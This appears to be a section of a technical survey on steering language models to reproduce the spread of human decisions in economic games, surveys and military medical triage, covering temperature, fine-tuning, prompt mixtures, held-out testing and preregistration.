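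The two largest Qwen 2.5 models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, reproduced seven of the nine experiments, while the 7-billion-parameter version reproduced three. But the Wasserstein distances from the human decisions were large for every model. In the newspaper task, people's orders varied widely, while the models' orders clustered on a few values. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance in four experiments. In two others, the difference in averages contributed more than the difference in spread.

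A model that simulates customers can match the average human order and still mislead people who use it to design a real system. For example, a warehouse that stocks enough for the average order will run out if a few customers order far more, and its designers would not discover this from a model that never produces large orders.

Zhang and colleagues also added the instruction "Explain your reasoning process first", which mostly changed the average and had little effect on the spread. In the three-dice task, shopkeepers paid for stock themselves in one condition, and customers paid in advance in the other. With the instruction, Llama's average order rose from 9.2 to 10.0 in the first condition and from 7.9 to 9.5 in the second. Both averages moved closer to people's, but the difference between the conditions, which the experiment was designed to measure, shrank from 1.26 items to 0.45.

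### Why the decisions vary too little

Feng and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict text favours common answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model gets the best score in such training by giving each answer its true probability. If 47% of people accept a toss, the ideal prediction is 47%, and a model that always predicted "reject" would do very badly. Feng and colleagues also mention low temperature as a possible cause, but they found consistent results at four settings from 0 to 1.

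Training on human preferences is a more plausible cause. In this later stage, people compare a model's answers, and the developers adjust it to produce the kind that people prefer. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the standard formula for the result:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here π<sub>0</sub> is the model's probability of answer *y* before this training, *r* is the reward for that answer, and β controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the model starts at the human rate of 47% on the lose-5 toss, and the raters mildly prefer accepting, so "accept" earns 0.3 more reward than "reject". If β is 0.1, the training multiplies the odds of accepting by *e*³, or about 20, which raises the acceptance rate to 95%.

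The evidence for this is mixed. Skobelev and colleagues cite one study in which preference training reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction-following. Another study found that in some model families, most of the loss of variety occurred earlier, when the models learned from example answers.

Calculation is another cause, because the 2026 models that mostly computed the expected value of a gamble had almost no source of variation. But greater competence alone doesn't explain why models differ from people. In the 11 experiments where Wu and colleagues could score answers as right or wrong, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini also resembled people more closely in the experiments where it did better relative to them.

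Sometimes the task itself produces the narrow spread. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 20 models predict people's moves in economic games and their answers to a personality survey, often from facts about the individual. They pooled the predictions and compared them with the real distribution. For six general-purpose models that ranked near the top, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard deviation of the predictions was only 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation.

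Even the best possible predictions would show some of that shortfall. If the known facts about people explain 36% of the variance in their answers, the best predictions from those facts will have only 60% of the answers' standard deviation, because the facts can't predict the remaining variance. A model can widen its spread by adding random variation, but this makes its individual predictions worse. The results fit this trade-off. Centaur-70B, which its developers had trained on psychology experiments, reached 93% of the human standard deviation and ranked second at matching distributions, but 18th at predicting individuals.

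### Whether a higher temperature helps

Raising the temperature usually makes answers more varied, but not necessarily more human, because it pushes every answer towards an even split, including those on which people agree. For example, a model might accept the lose-5 toss 98% of the time and the lose-2 toss 99.9% of the time. Lowering the first rate to 55%, near the human level, would take a temperature of about 19. The model would then accept the lose-2 toss only 59% of the time, although 98% of people accept it.

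Zhang and colleagues got the best results from changing the temperature. They tried settings from 0.5 to 4 on Qwen 2.5 32B and also varied how many unlikely tokens the model could choose from. The best combinations reduced the Wasserstein distance to the human data by 12% to 76%, depending on the experiment. Above a temperature of 1.5, the model often failed to return usable numbers, and the researchers excluded those simulations. The best combination differed between experiments, and they chose it by its distance to the same human data, so a researcher without human data wouldn't know which one to use.

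*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that in word-association tests, where people name the first word that comes to mind, higher temperatures made models' answers more varied but generally less typical of people. At a temperature of 2, a Mistral model gave 33.8 different answers per word on average, compared with 38.4 for a hundred people, while a Qwen model gave only 2.6. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) also found that adding randomness did not steadily make models more like people. On one of its measures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to people at temperatures of 0.75 and 0.90, while GPT-4o was unlike them at every setting.

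### Fine-tuning on human answers

Retraining a model on human answers lies outside steering, but it shows whether language models are bound to vary too little. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical:

$$C(p) = \sum_x p(x)^2$$

The collision ratio is the chance that two of the model's answers match, divided by the same chance for human answers. In the dictator game example, two human offers match 25% of the time and two offers from the narrow model match 50% of the time, so the ratio is 2. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than human answers do, and a ratio below 1 means they vary more. But the wild model would get the ideal ratio of 1, because the ratio doesn't depend on what the answers are.

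Four small Gemma and Qwen models were retrained on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt contained a description of a demographic group and one survey question. Before retraining, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After retraining on more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

Retraining on smaller sets could make the results worse. Qwen3.5-2B started close to 1, rose to 2.22 on one survey after a little retraining, and then recovered. In a separate test on computer programs, both Qwen models started more varied than human programmers and both Gemma models started less varied. Retraining moved all four closer to the human level.

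Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on how wrong the variety can be:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{KL(p\,\|\,q)}$$

If retraining brings the KL divergence from the human answers close to zero, the model's collision probability must also approach the human value. This guarantee is weak unless the fit is very good. At a divergence of 0.01, the formula still allows a gap of 0.1, and it places no limit on the gap for the narrow model, whose divergence is infinite.

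Under-dispersion is therefore not a fixed property of language models, but correcting it takes a lot of data. Someone who already has 3,000 answers from the target population may have little need to simulate it on the same questions. Skobelev and colleagues tested the improvement on respondents they had left out of the training and showed that it extends to new people. It is less certain that it extends to new kinds of task. In Wu and colleagues' text experiments, Centaur matched average human answers less well than the ordinary instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B (*R*² of 0.42 against 0.48), although both came from the same base model.

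It seems much easier to teach a model how decisions are distributed across a population than to teach it what each person will decide. Huang and colleagues retrained two open models on about 650,000 examples, most of them from games and surveys. The models' match with human distributions improved by 46% to 63%, but their predictions of individual people improved by only 4% to 12%.

### What a match establishes

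If a steered model's decisions differ from a human distribution by no more than two human samples differ from each other, the model can stand in for that distribution on that task. The match is little evidence of how the model arrived at its decisions, because a random number generator set to the human percentages would pass the same test.

Zhang and colleagues found models that reproduced only part of the human pattern of reasoning. In their queueing task, customers see how long they would have to wait for a product of unknown quality, then decide whether to buy it. If some earlier customers knew the quality, a short wait suggests that the product is bad and a long wait suggests that it is good. When informed customers might be present, GPT-4's purchases at the shortest wait fell from 100% to 12%, but it did not respond to the good sign of a long wait. DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite pattern,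 with purchases at a three-week wait rising from 1% to 89% while it kept buying at the shortest wait. A researcher who tested only one wait length could have concluded that either model reasoned as people do.

A model may also match human decisions because it remembers the experiment, since published experiments often appear in training data. Wu and colleagues asked models to name the paper from the experiment's materials alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175. It didn't match people significantly better on the experiments whose papers it came closest to naming. Simple recall is therefore unlikely to explain its overall score, though a model could remember a result without remembering the paper's title.

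A stronger test changes the situation and checks whether the model's decisions change as people's do. In the auction, a model could match the pooled distribution of human prices and still fail to raise its price when more bidders arrive. In the dictator game, the researcher could ask the four people for a third offer. Those with a fixed idea of fairness would repeat their earlier offer, while those who had changed their minds before might do so again. A single prompt run many times can imitate only the second group. Imitating the first group takes several prompts, each producing its own stable offer.

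## Fitting prompts to human data

Fitting to human data means choosing prompts, or the proportions in which to mix them, so that the model's decisions match human ones. With enough prompts to choose from, it is easy to match human decisions on one task, but much harder to find prompts that also do so on a held-out task, meaning one not used to choose the prompts.

### Two meanings of calibration

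Researchers often call this kind of fitting calibration. In an older sense of the word, a forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Researchers test a fit by comparing the model's decisions with people's on a held-out task, using a distance such as total variation. To test whether stated probabilities are calibrated in this older sense, they need to know which events happened or which answers were right.

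A common score for stated probabilities is the Brier score. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the stated probability of an event, and *o*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Another score, expected calibration error, is calculated by grouping answers by stated confidence and finding the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each group. The score is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

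In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had estimated 50% every time. Its calibration error, 0.513, nearly equals the gap between the two averages, which can only happen if the model was overconfident at practically every level of confidence. Letting a model choose problems by its own confidence tends to select the ones it is overconfident about, so the gap might be smaller on conjectures chosen by someone else.

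Recent models are much better calibrated when they label texts. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports a median calibration error of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 over 15 labelling tasks. Accuracy is not a reliable guide to calibration, since the most accurate of the 15 models tested on 200 questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated.

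A model can match human choices perfectly and still score badly on calibration. On the lose-5 toss, 47% of the car buyers accepted. Suppose a model gives "accept" 47% and "reject" 53%, and a researcher treats the majority's answer as the correct one. "Reject" is then always correct, but the model gives it only 53%, so its calibration error is 0.47. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) makes this argument about any task where people disagree. To improve its score, the model would have to move its probabilities away from the human shares.

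The share of people who choose an answer is also not the probability that the answer is correct, as *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out. For example, if each of 101 independent judges has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The coin tosses have no correct answer, so only the fit to human data matters.

### Mixing prompts

To mix prompts, a researcher gives each simulated person one prompt from a set, in fixed proportions. If a share *w* of them get a cautious prompt and the rest get a bold one, the mixture accepts a gamble at the rate

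$$p_{\text{mix}} = w\,p_{\text{cautious}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{bold}}$$

Here is an invented case in which half of the simulated people get each prompt.

| | Cautious prompt | Bold prompt | Equal mixture | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 20% | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| Gamble 2 | 5% | 80% | 42.5% | 25% |

The mixture fits Gamble 1 exactly because the researcher adjusted the share of each prompt to match the human rate. The same two prompts could have matched any rate from 20% to 90%, so this fit is not evidence for the mixture. Gamble 2 does test the mixture, because the share was already fixed, and there the mixture's rate differs from the human rate by 17.5 points.

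Changing the share of simulated people who get the cautious prompt doesn't solve the problem. To match people on Gamble 2, the share would have to be 73%, and the mixture would then accept Gamble 1 only 39% of the time. A share of 62% minimizes the squared error but still misses by 8 or 9 points on each gamble. From Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, acceptance falls by 15 points with the cautious prompt and by 10 with the bold one, so it falls by 10 to 15 points in any mixture, compared with 30 among people. The researcher therefore needs different prompts, and also a third gamble to test them on, because Gamble 2 is no longer held out once it has influenced the choice of prompts.

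Each simulated person should keep the same prompt throughout. When simulated people in the equal mixture are offered Gamble 1 twice, 42.5% accept both times. If they all shared a single prompt with a 55% acceptance rate, only 30% would. Mixing prompts can therefore produce stable differences between simulated people.

With a larger set of prompts, the researcher looks for the shares that minimise the distance *d* between the human distribution *P* and the mixture:

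$$\min_{w}\; d\Big(P,\ \sum_{k} w_k \hat{P}_k\Big), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Here *P̂*<sub>k</sub> is the distribution of decisions that prompt *k* produces. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) describes a way to do this with a large pool of personas. The method first divides how common each persona's answers are among people by how common they are in the pool. If 30% of people but only 10% of personas give a certain pattern of answers, each persona with that pattern scores 3. The method keeps the personas with high scores, then sets how often to sample each one according to how far its answers are from human ones. But no weighting can supply an answer that none of the prompts produces. No weighting of the two prompts in the invented case could reach an acceptance rate of 95%.

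### Choosing prompts that carry over

A held-out test can be too easy if it resembles the task used for fitting. In Manning and Horton's dictator game example, people divide $20, and one prompt instructs the model to offer between $6 and $9. If the researcher fitted this prompt to a random half of the people, it would still fit the other half, because both halves played the same game. Only a test on a different game, such as one with $5 to divide, can distinguish that instruction from "self-interested but fair".

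Their method has four steps:

1. Find human data from at least two different settings in which the same motives probably drive people's decisions. Use one for fitting and keep the other for testing.
2. Write candidate prompts based on a theory of those motives.
3. Fit the prompts to the first setting, either by finding the best mixture or by tuning numbers written into a prompt.
4. Test the result on the other setting, and compare it with the unsteered model.

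Prompts that pass can then predict behaviour in new settings where no human data exist.

#### Fitting a mixture to one game

Manning and Horton tried the method on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, using a game that Arad and Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is the safe choice. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on.

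The candidate prompts are based on level-k reasoning, the theory that people differ in how many of these steps they take. Of 108 students, 62% asked for 17 or 18. Without steering, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs.

The researchers wrote ten prompts and ran each one 100 times. In the best mixture of these prompts, "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker" had a share of 47%, a prompt ranging from level 0 to level 5 had 34%, and one about picking lower numbers at random had 11%. Five of the ten had a share of zero, including one that told the model it was *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory.

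They tested the mixture on two variants of the game. In the costless variant, every request below 20 pays 17 shekels, so asking for even less doesn't reduce the payment further. The cycle variant adds a bonus for asking for 20 when the other player asks for 11. Students asked for more in both variants, mostly 18 to 20.

For comparison, the researchers fitted three sets of prompts not based on any theory: twenty historical figures, the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types, and ten prompts that each told the model to always pick a particular number. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the students' choices, so lower values mean a closer fit.

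| Prompts | Original game (fitting) | Costless variant (test) | Cycle variant (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Levels of reasoning | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Historical figures | 2.16 | worse than none | worse than none |
| Personality types | 2.36 | worse than none | worse than none |
| Always pick one number | 0 | worse than none | worse than none |

The historical figures and personality types failed even on the game used for fitting, because almost all of them asked for 19. The best mixture of historical figures was 89% Julius Caesar. The prompts that each always picked a single number fitted perfectly, for the same reason that the equal mixture fitted Gamble 1. With one prompt for every possible answer, a mixture can match any distribution, but its answers stay the same when the rules change.

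The agents prompted with levels of reasoning also wrote out their thoughts before choosing, while the unsteered model received only the rules of the game, so writing out thoughts may explain part of the improvement. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because the agents prompted with historical figures went through the same fitting procedure and hardly improved.

The two variants are also a weak test because the theory that supplied the candidate prompts had already been checked against the test data. Arad and Rubinstein had used all three games to conclude that most people reason up to three steps ahead.

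#### Four new games

New games avoid this problem. Manning and Horton wrote four, three with numbers from 1 to 10 and one with numbers from 1 to 7. They preregistered the prompts and each prompt's share, putting both on public record in advance, and collected all the model's answers before 955 people played.

The mixture's divergence from people's choices was 53% to 73% lower than the unsteered model's. In two of the games, it predicted the new players' choices better than the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's students did. Each set of prompts without a theory failed to improve on the unsteered model in at least two of the four games. The prompts that always picked one number could not have improved on it, though, because they still asked for numbers from 11 to 20 in games where the highest number was 10 or 7.

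#### A random sample from 883,320 games

Four games chosen by researchers may happen to suit their prompts, so Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games that vary in the range of numbers, the payments, the size of the bonus, and the rule for winning it. In some games the players have to coordinate, and in others only one of them can win the bonus. They drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained, or about three people per game.

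They measured how much probability the mixture gave to the choices people actually made, compared with another prediction. For each game *s*, they averaged the difference in log-probability over its players:

$$\Lambda_s = \frac{1}{m_s}\sum_{j=1}^{m_s}\left[\ln p_{\text{mix}}(y_{s,j}) - \ln p_{\text{other}}(y_{s,j})\right]$$

Here *y*<sub>s,j</sub> is the choice of player *j*, and *m*<sub>s</sub> is the number of players. Averaging Λ over all games and taking the exponential gives a typical ratio between the two probabilities.

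| Other prediction | How it works | Ratio in favour of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-4o | 100 runs per game with only the rules | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Players reason to different depths, starting from random choice | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium | No player could gain by changing strategy alone | 1.38 |
| Uniform guess | Every option is equally likely | 1.22 |

The mixture beat all four alternatives, the strongest of which was the uniform guess in the last row. The uniform guess gave people's choices about 1.26 times as much probability as unsteered GPT-4o did (1.54 divided by 1.22), and by the same calculation it also beat both game-theoretic models. The most informative figure is therefore 1.22, the mixture's advantage over a guess that uses no information about how people play.

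This measure heavily penalises a prediction that puts nearly all its probability on one answer, as unsteered GPT-4o often does. The researchers softened the penalty by assuming 20% random play for every prediction except the cognitive hierarchy model, which already includes some. Even so, part of the mixture's advantage over GPT-4o probably comes from its wider spread of answers. Spread can't explain the whole advantage, because a uniform guess has the widest spread possible and still scored worse than the mixture. The option that the mixture rated most likely matched the choices of 24% of the players, whereas random guessing would have matched about 9%.

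Since the games were a random sample, the average result should hold for the whole family of 883,320, though not for auctions or medical decisions. Three players per game are enough because the variance of the average over *n* games is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}[\Lambda] + \text{E}\left[\frac{V_s}{m_s}\right]\right)$$

Var[Λ] measures how much the mixture's true advantage differs between games, and *V*<sub>s</sub> measures how much it differs between players of the same game. Doubling the players in each game shrinks only the second term, while doubling the number of games shrinks both. A researcher with a fixed number of participants should therefore test a fitted prompt on many tasks with a few people each.

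### Tuning numbers inside a prompt

A researcher can also write a number into the prompt and adjust it until the model's decisions match human decisions. This allows finer control than a fixed description, such as the loss-averse investor profile that made the model more loss-averse than people. Manning and Horton tried this on games from a 2002 study by Charness and Rabin, in which one player chooses between two ways of dividing money. For example, the player can keep 600 and give 400, or keep 300 and give 700.

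The prompt gave the model a score from 1 to 10 on each of three motives: increasing the total payout, self-interest and dislike of inequality. A search program tried 20 combinations of settings for a group of three agents and kept the one that best matched the human choices in six games. The error is the average difference between the share of people and the share of agents who chose a given option.

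| Games | Error without steering | Error after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Six games used for fitting | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Twenty two-stage games, first player | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Twenty two-stage games, second player | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Eight new three-player games | 0.259 | 0.206 |

The improvement held up well on the two-stage games but shrank to about 21% on the new ones, which 494 people played. When the researchers replaced the three motives with fondness for the sitcom *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and swimming ability, no setting brought the model's decisions closer to people's, even on the games used for fitting.

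The fitted numbers are hard to interpret as descriptions of people. One of the three agents scored 10 for both self-interest and dislike of inequality, and another scored 3 or less for everything. The numbers are settings that worked on GPT-4o, and a different model could easily need others.

### Building a population from measured traits

Another approach takes the whole population of prompts from a survey, so nobody has to choose their proportions. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) applies it to the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of 100 coins to a responder, who can accept or reject. Rejecting leaves both with nothing, so a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low offers.

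The researchers used an existing survey that measured 21 traits in 1,000 Americans, including altruism, patience and several kinds of risk aversion. They gave each of 1,000 simulated players one real respondent's measurements, along with details such as age and gender. A shorter version of the prompt used only six of the traits. The table gives the Wasserstein distance from human decisions on the paper's scale, so lower is better.

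| Model | Role | No traits | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Responder | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Responder | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Responder | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4o | Proposer | 1.13 | 0.961 | 0.923 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Without traits, all three models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins. When given traits, they rejected unfair offers more often. With the better version of the prompt for each model, the distance from human responders fell by 58% to 69%.

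Proposers improved less, by 14% to 33%. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that a responder's decision depends directly on measured traits such as dislike of inequality, while a proposer also has to predict what the responder will accept.

The personas were written without the ultimatum data, so this is a fairer test than it would be for a fitted mixture. But Gemini did better with six traits and GPT-4o with 21, and picking the better version after seeing the results amounts to fitting to the test data. The traits and the game decisions also came from different people, so the experiment can't show whether a person's traits predict that person's choices. A useful control would be to shuffle the traits between respondents, to check whether real combinations of traits matter or any varied set of personas would work as well.

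Adding traits to a prompt seems to help only when they are relevant to the decision. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to infer personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories or survey answers. On the General Social Survey, personas from film reviews had a total variation distance of 0.169 from the real answers, the same as with no information about the group. Stating a single fact, such as "You are Male", reduced the distance to 0.151. Much of the problem was that the model guessed the reviewers' demographics wrongly and put personas in the wrong groups. Personas based on answers to the same survey predicted answers to held-out questions better, and they improved as the model saw more answers.

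### How fitting goes wrong

#### Too many prompts tried

If none of 100 prompts makes a model resemble people, but each has a 5% chance of matching the human data by luck, the chance that at least one matches is 99.4%.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* shows that a setup chosen to match one group of people can match another group badly. It compares 252 combinations of model, settings, personal details and question format, using two attitude scales that 85 people had completed. In a random half of these people, the correlation between the scales was 0.165, and the closest combination gave 0.169. In the other half, the human correlation was 0.357, and the same combination gave −0.02.

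The human figure rose by 0.19 between the two halves and the simulated one fell by 0.19, so they contributed equally to that miss. With only about 42 people in each half, the human figure was too uncertain to fit. A second experiment used 500 people and a broader measure of agreement, which fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

The best combination also depended on the task. GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5, with full personal details, did best in the second experiment but beat only about a quarter of the combinations in the first.

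Preregistration guards against this kind of selection. Before seeing any results, the researcher records the purpose of the simulation, the human data, the candidate prompts and the measure of success. If the researcher then reports the results of every candidate, readers can see how unusual the best one was. Preregistration also exposes later changes. Manning and Horton had to disclose that they added the cognitive hierarchy comparison afterwards, and that their registered count of games was too high because it included duplicates.

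#### Gains that shrink on test data

The prompt with the highest score usually owes that score partly to quality and partly to chance, and the part due to chance doesn't carry over to new data. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) measured the resulting drop in score on benchmarks with correct answers. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, using one set of questions for feedback and a validation set to choose the best version. A test set was held out until the end.

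Across 17 rewritten prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation sets and 5.2 on the test sets. Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation, three did worse on the test, each by one question. In a separate check, the researchers let the optimiser see test questions, and accuracy reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them.

An average can also hide many individual changes. On a legal task, one rewritten prompt corrected eight wrong answers but made nine correct ones wrong, so the total number of correct answers fell by only one. An average fit to human data can hide similar changes, so researchers should report how far the model's decisions are from people's on each task as well as on average.

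For steering, the researcher should split the data by task as well as by person. Some tasks are for writing prompts, others are for choosing between them, and a final group is used only once, to test the chosen prompt. If there are too few tasks for three groups, the researcher can leave out one task at a time and fit on the rest. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) does this when it adjusts the spread of simulated survey answers. It fits the adjustment for each question on all the other questions.

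#### Human data the model has already read

GPT-4o's training text may well include Arad and Rubinstein's results. A prompt about levels of reasoning could then work by cueing the model to reproduce those results, and the prompt would pass a test on any game their paper describes. Splitting the human data into one part for fitting and another for testing doesn't help, because the training text could include both.

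The best guard against memorization is to write new tasks after the model's training has ended and record its answers before people take part. Manning and Horton accept that a strict guarantee would need data that played no part in building the model, which outsiders can't verify for a commercial model. Sampling from a very large family of games limits the effect of memorization, since a few remembered games would hardly change the average.

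#### A new model version

A prompt is fitted to one version of a model, which the provider may later replace. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study in which Ma and colleagues examined models that detect toxic comments. After updates, 10.9% of individual predictions got worse. Even updates that improved overall accuracy usually made some previously correct answers wrong.

Fitting prompts also affects some models more than others. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, ranked five models from 2024 on eight tasks, before and after optimising the instructions for each model. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They optimised each prompt only once, so some of the change in rankings may be due to chance, and they didn't test whether a prompt optimised for one model works on another.

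A complete record of the exact model version, the date and settings, every prompt tried, the final proportions, and the raw answers lets a researcher rerun the held-out tasks whenever the version changes. If the match has worsened, the researcher needs to refit the prompts and find new held-out tasks, because the old ones influenced the decision to refit.

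## A worked case: medical triage

Anyone fitting a prompt to human decisions must first choose whose decisions to match. This choice is hard in medical triage, the practice of deciding who gets treated first when there are more patients than the staff can help. Suppose the only ambulance crew in a rural area has just loaded a wounded man when the police tell them he is an armed robber. The clerk he shot is still in the shop, hurt just as badly, and the ambulance has room for one patient. Two paramedics could agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether to unload the robber.

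*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on 62 scenarios of this kind. It describes the disagreements using six attributes, which are lasting tendencies in how a person decides. Each option in a scenario is labeled high or low on an attribute.

| Attribute | What someone at the high end does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Sticks to the rules even when an exception looks sensible | 3 |
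| Fairness | Treats people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers outcomes that vary less, even if the expected result is a little worse | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people, even by withholding care from some | 21 |

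Neither option is correct, but the labels let researchers check whether the steering worked. A model steered towards continuing care should keep the robber in the ambulance, and a model steered away from it should take the clerk. But the attributes overlap, so a prompt aimed at one can easily change the model's score on another. For example, unloading the robber because of his crime shows high moral desert and, by the definition above, low fairness.

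### The In the Moment programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded this work through its In the Moment programme. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), programme manager Matt Turek explains that the usual tests of AI assume people agree on the right answer. The programme borrowed an alternative from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers compare a computer-drawn outline with the spread of outlines that experts draw. Software whose outlines fall within that spread over many trials counts as comparable to a human.

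DARPA also planned to test trust by showing triage professionals the decisions of an aligned algorithm, an unaligned one and a human, without revealing which was which, and asking which decision-maker they would delegate to. It left the research teams to find the attributes. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, from 2025, defines an attribute as something other than competence that shapes an expert's hard decisions, and confirms that no standard set exists.

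#### Profiling a person

In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) built profiles of people from short triage problems called probes. One probe shows two casualties and offers five courses of action. The main experiments measured two attributes, "volume of life" and "quality of life". Volume of life is the priority a medic gives to saving as many people as possible. Quality of life is the priority given to patients likely to function well afterwards.

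Someone who usually tries to save the most people may still make exceptions, so Cohn and colleagues kept the whole distribution of a person's answers instead of the average. They turned the answers into a smooth curve with kernel density estimation, which replaces each answer with a small hump and adds the humps together. They then compared the person's distribution *P* with an algorithm's distribution *Q* using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

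$$JSD(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

This measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two, so unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it can't become infinite. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The narrow model in the dictator game example scores 0.31 against the human offers.

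#### Does a match increase trust?

In the first structured test, Cohn and colleagues had 32 military medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics rate their trust in various decision-makers, without knowing whether these were human or AI. A closer match between participant and decision-maker on either attribute did not predict more trust. One likely reason is that the profiles were rough, with only about 12 probes per attribute. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 per scenario. If each probe had only two answers, the standard error for a tendency of 50% would be 14 percentage points with 12 probes.

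For the next study, Cohn and colleagues gave participants an estimate of the severity of each casualty's injuries and showed them the options the decision-maker had rejected. A match now predicted trust and willingness to delegate for volume of life, but not for quality of life. They then rescored the same data by comparing each person's answers with those of a larger reference group, and the link appeared for both attributes. The new scoring may well be better, but they developed it after the old scoring had failed on quality of life, so that result needs a test on new people.

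The strongest result on delegation comes from a slide presentation by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They profiled 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, on four attributes: how much a patient's blame for the situation matters, how much belonging to the medic's own unit matters, how far medics protect their own safety, and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the current ones. Required to choose between an AI matched to their profile and a baseline AI, participants chose the matched one 85% of the time.

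The same participants' trust ratings were only weakly correlated with the match (0.22 and 0.23), so the match explained about 5% of the variation in trust. The two findings are compatible because a slight preference and a strong one look the same in a forced choice.

A profile should also predict what a person does outside the test that produced it. For this reason, DARPA's current web page for its *In the Moment* programme lists realistic virtual-reality testing as a goal. McVay and colleagues found that their profiles predicted behaviour in such a simulation, including the order in which people treated casualties, but they did not report effect sizes.

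#### Results and targets

One of the programme's targets is also 85%, and it is easy to mistake for a result. Kitware, which built some of the algorithms, describes this target in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. The goal for the second phase, which began in April 2025, was to raise the preference for aligned systems over baseline ones from 60% to 85%. For the first phase, Kitware reports only that its AI outperformed baseline models and earned higher trust ratings, and it gives no figures. McVay and colleagues do not state which phase their 85% comes from, though they matched the AI to several attributes at once, which was an aim of the second phase.

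British researchers have run similar trials in which medics learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with an AI. According to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*, the analysis was still under way.

### Votes for and against an option

Hu and colleagues steered their models with two system prompts per attribute, one high and one low. The high prompt for continuing care tells the model to favour current patients even if switching might help more people. The low prompt allows it to switch if that could lead to better results overall. They used Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023, so the results are dated, but the method works with any model.

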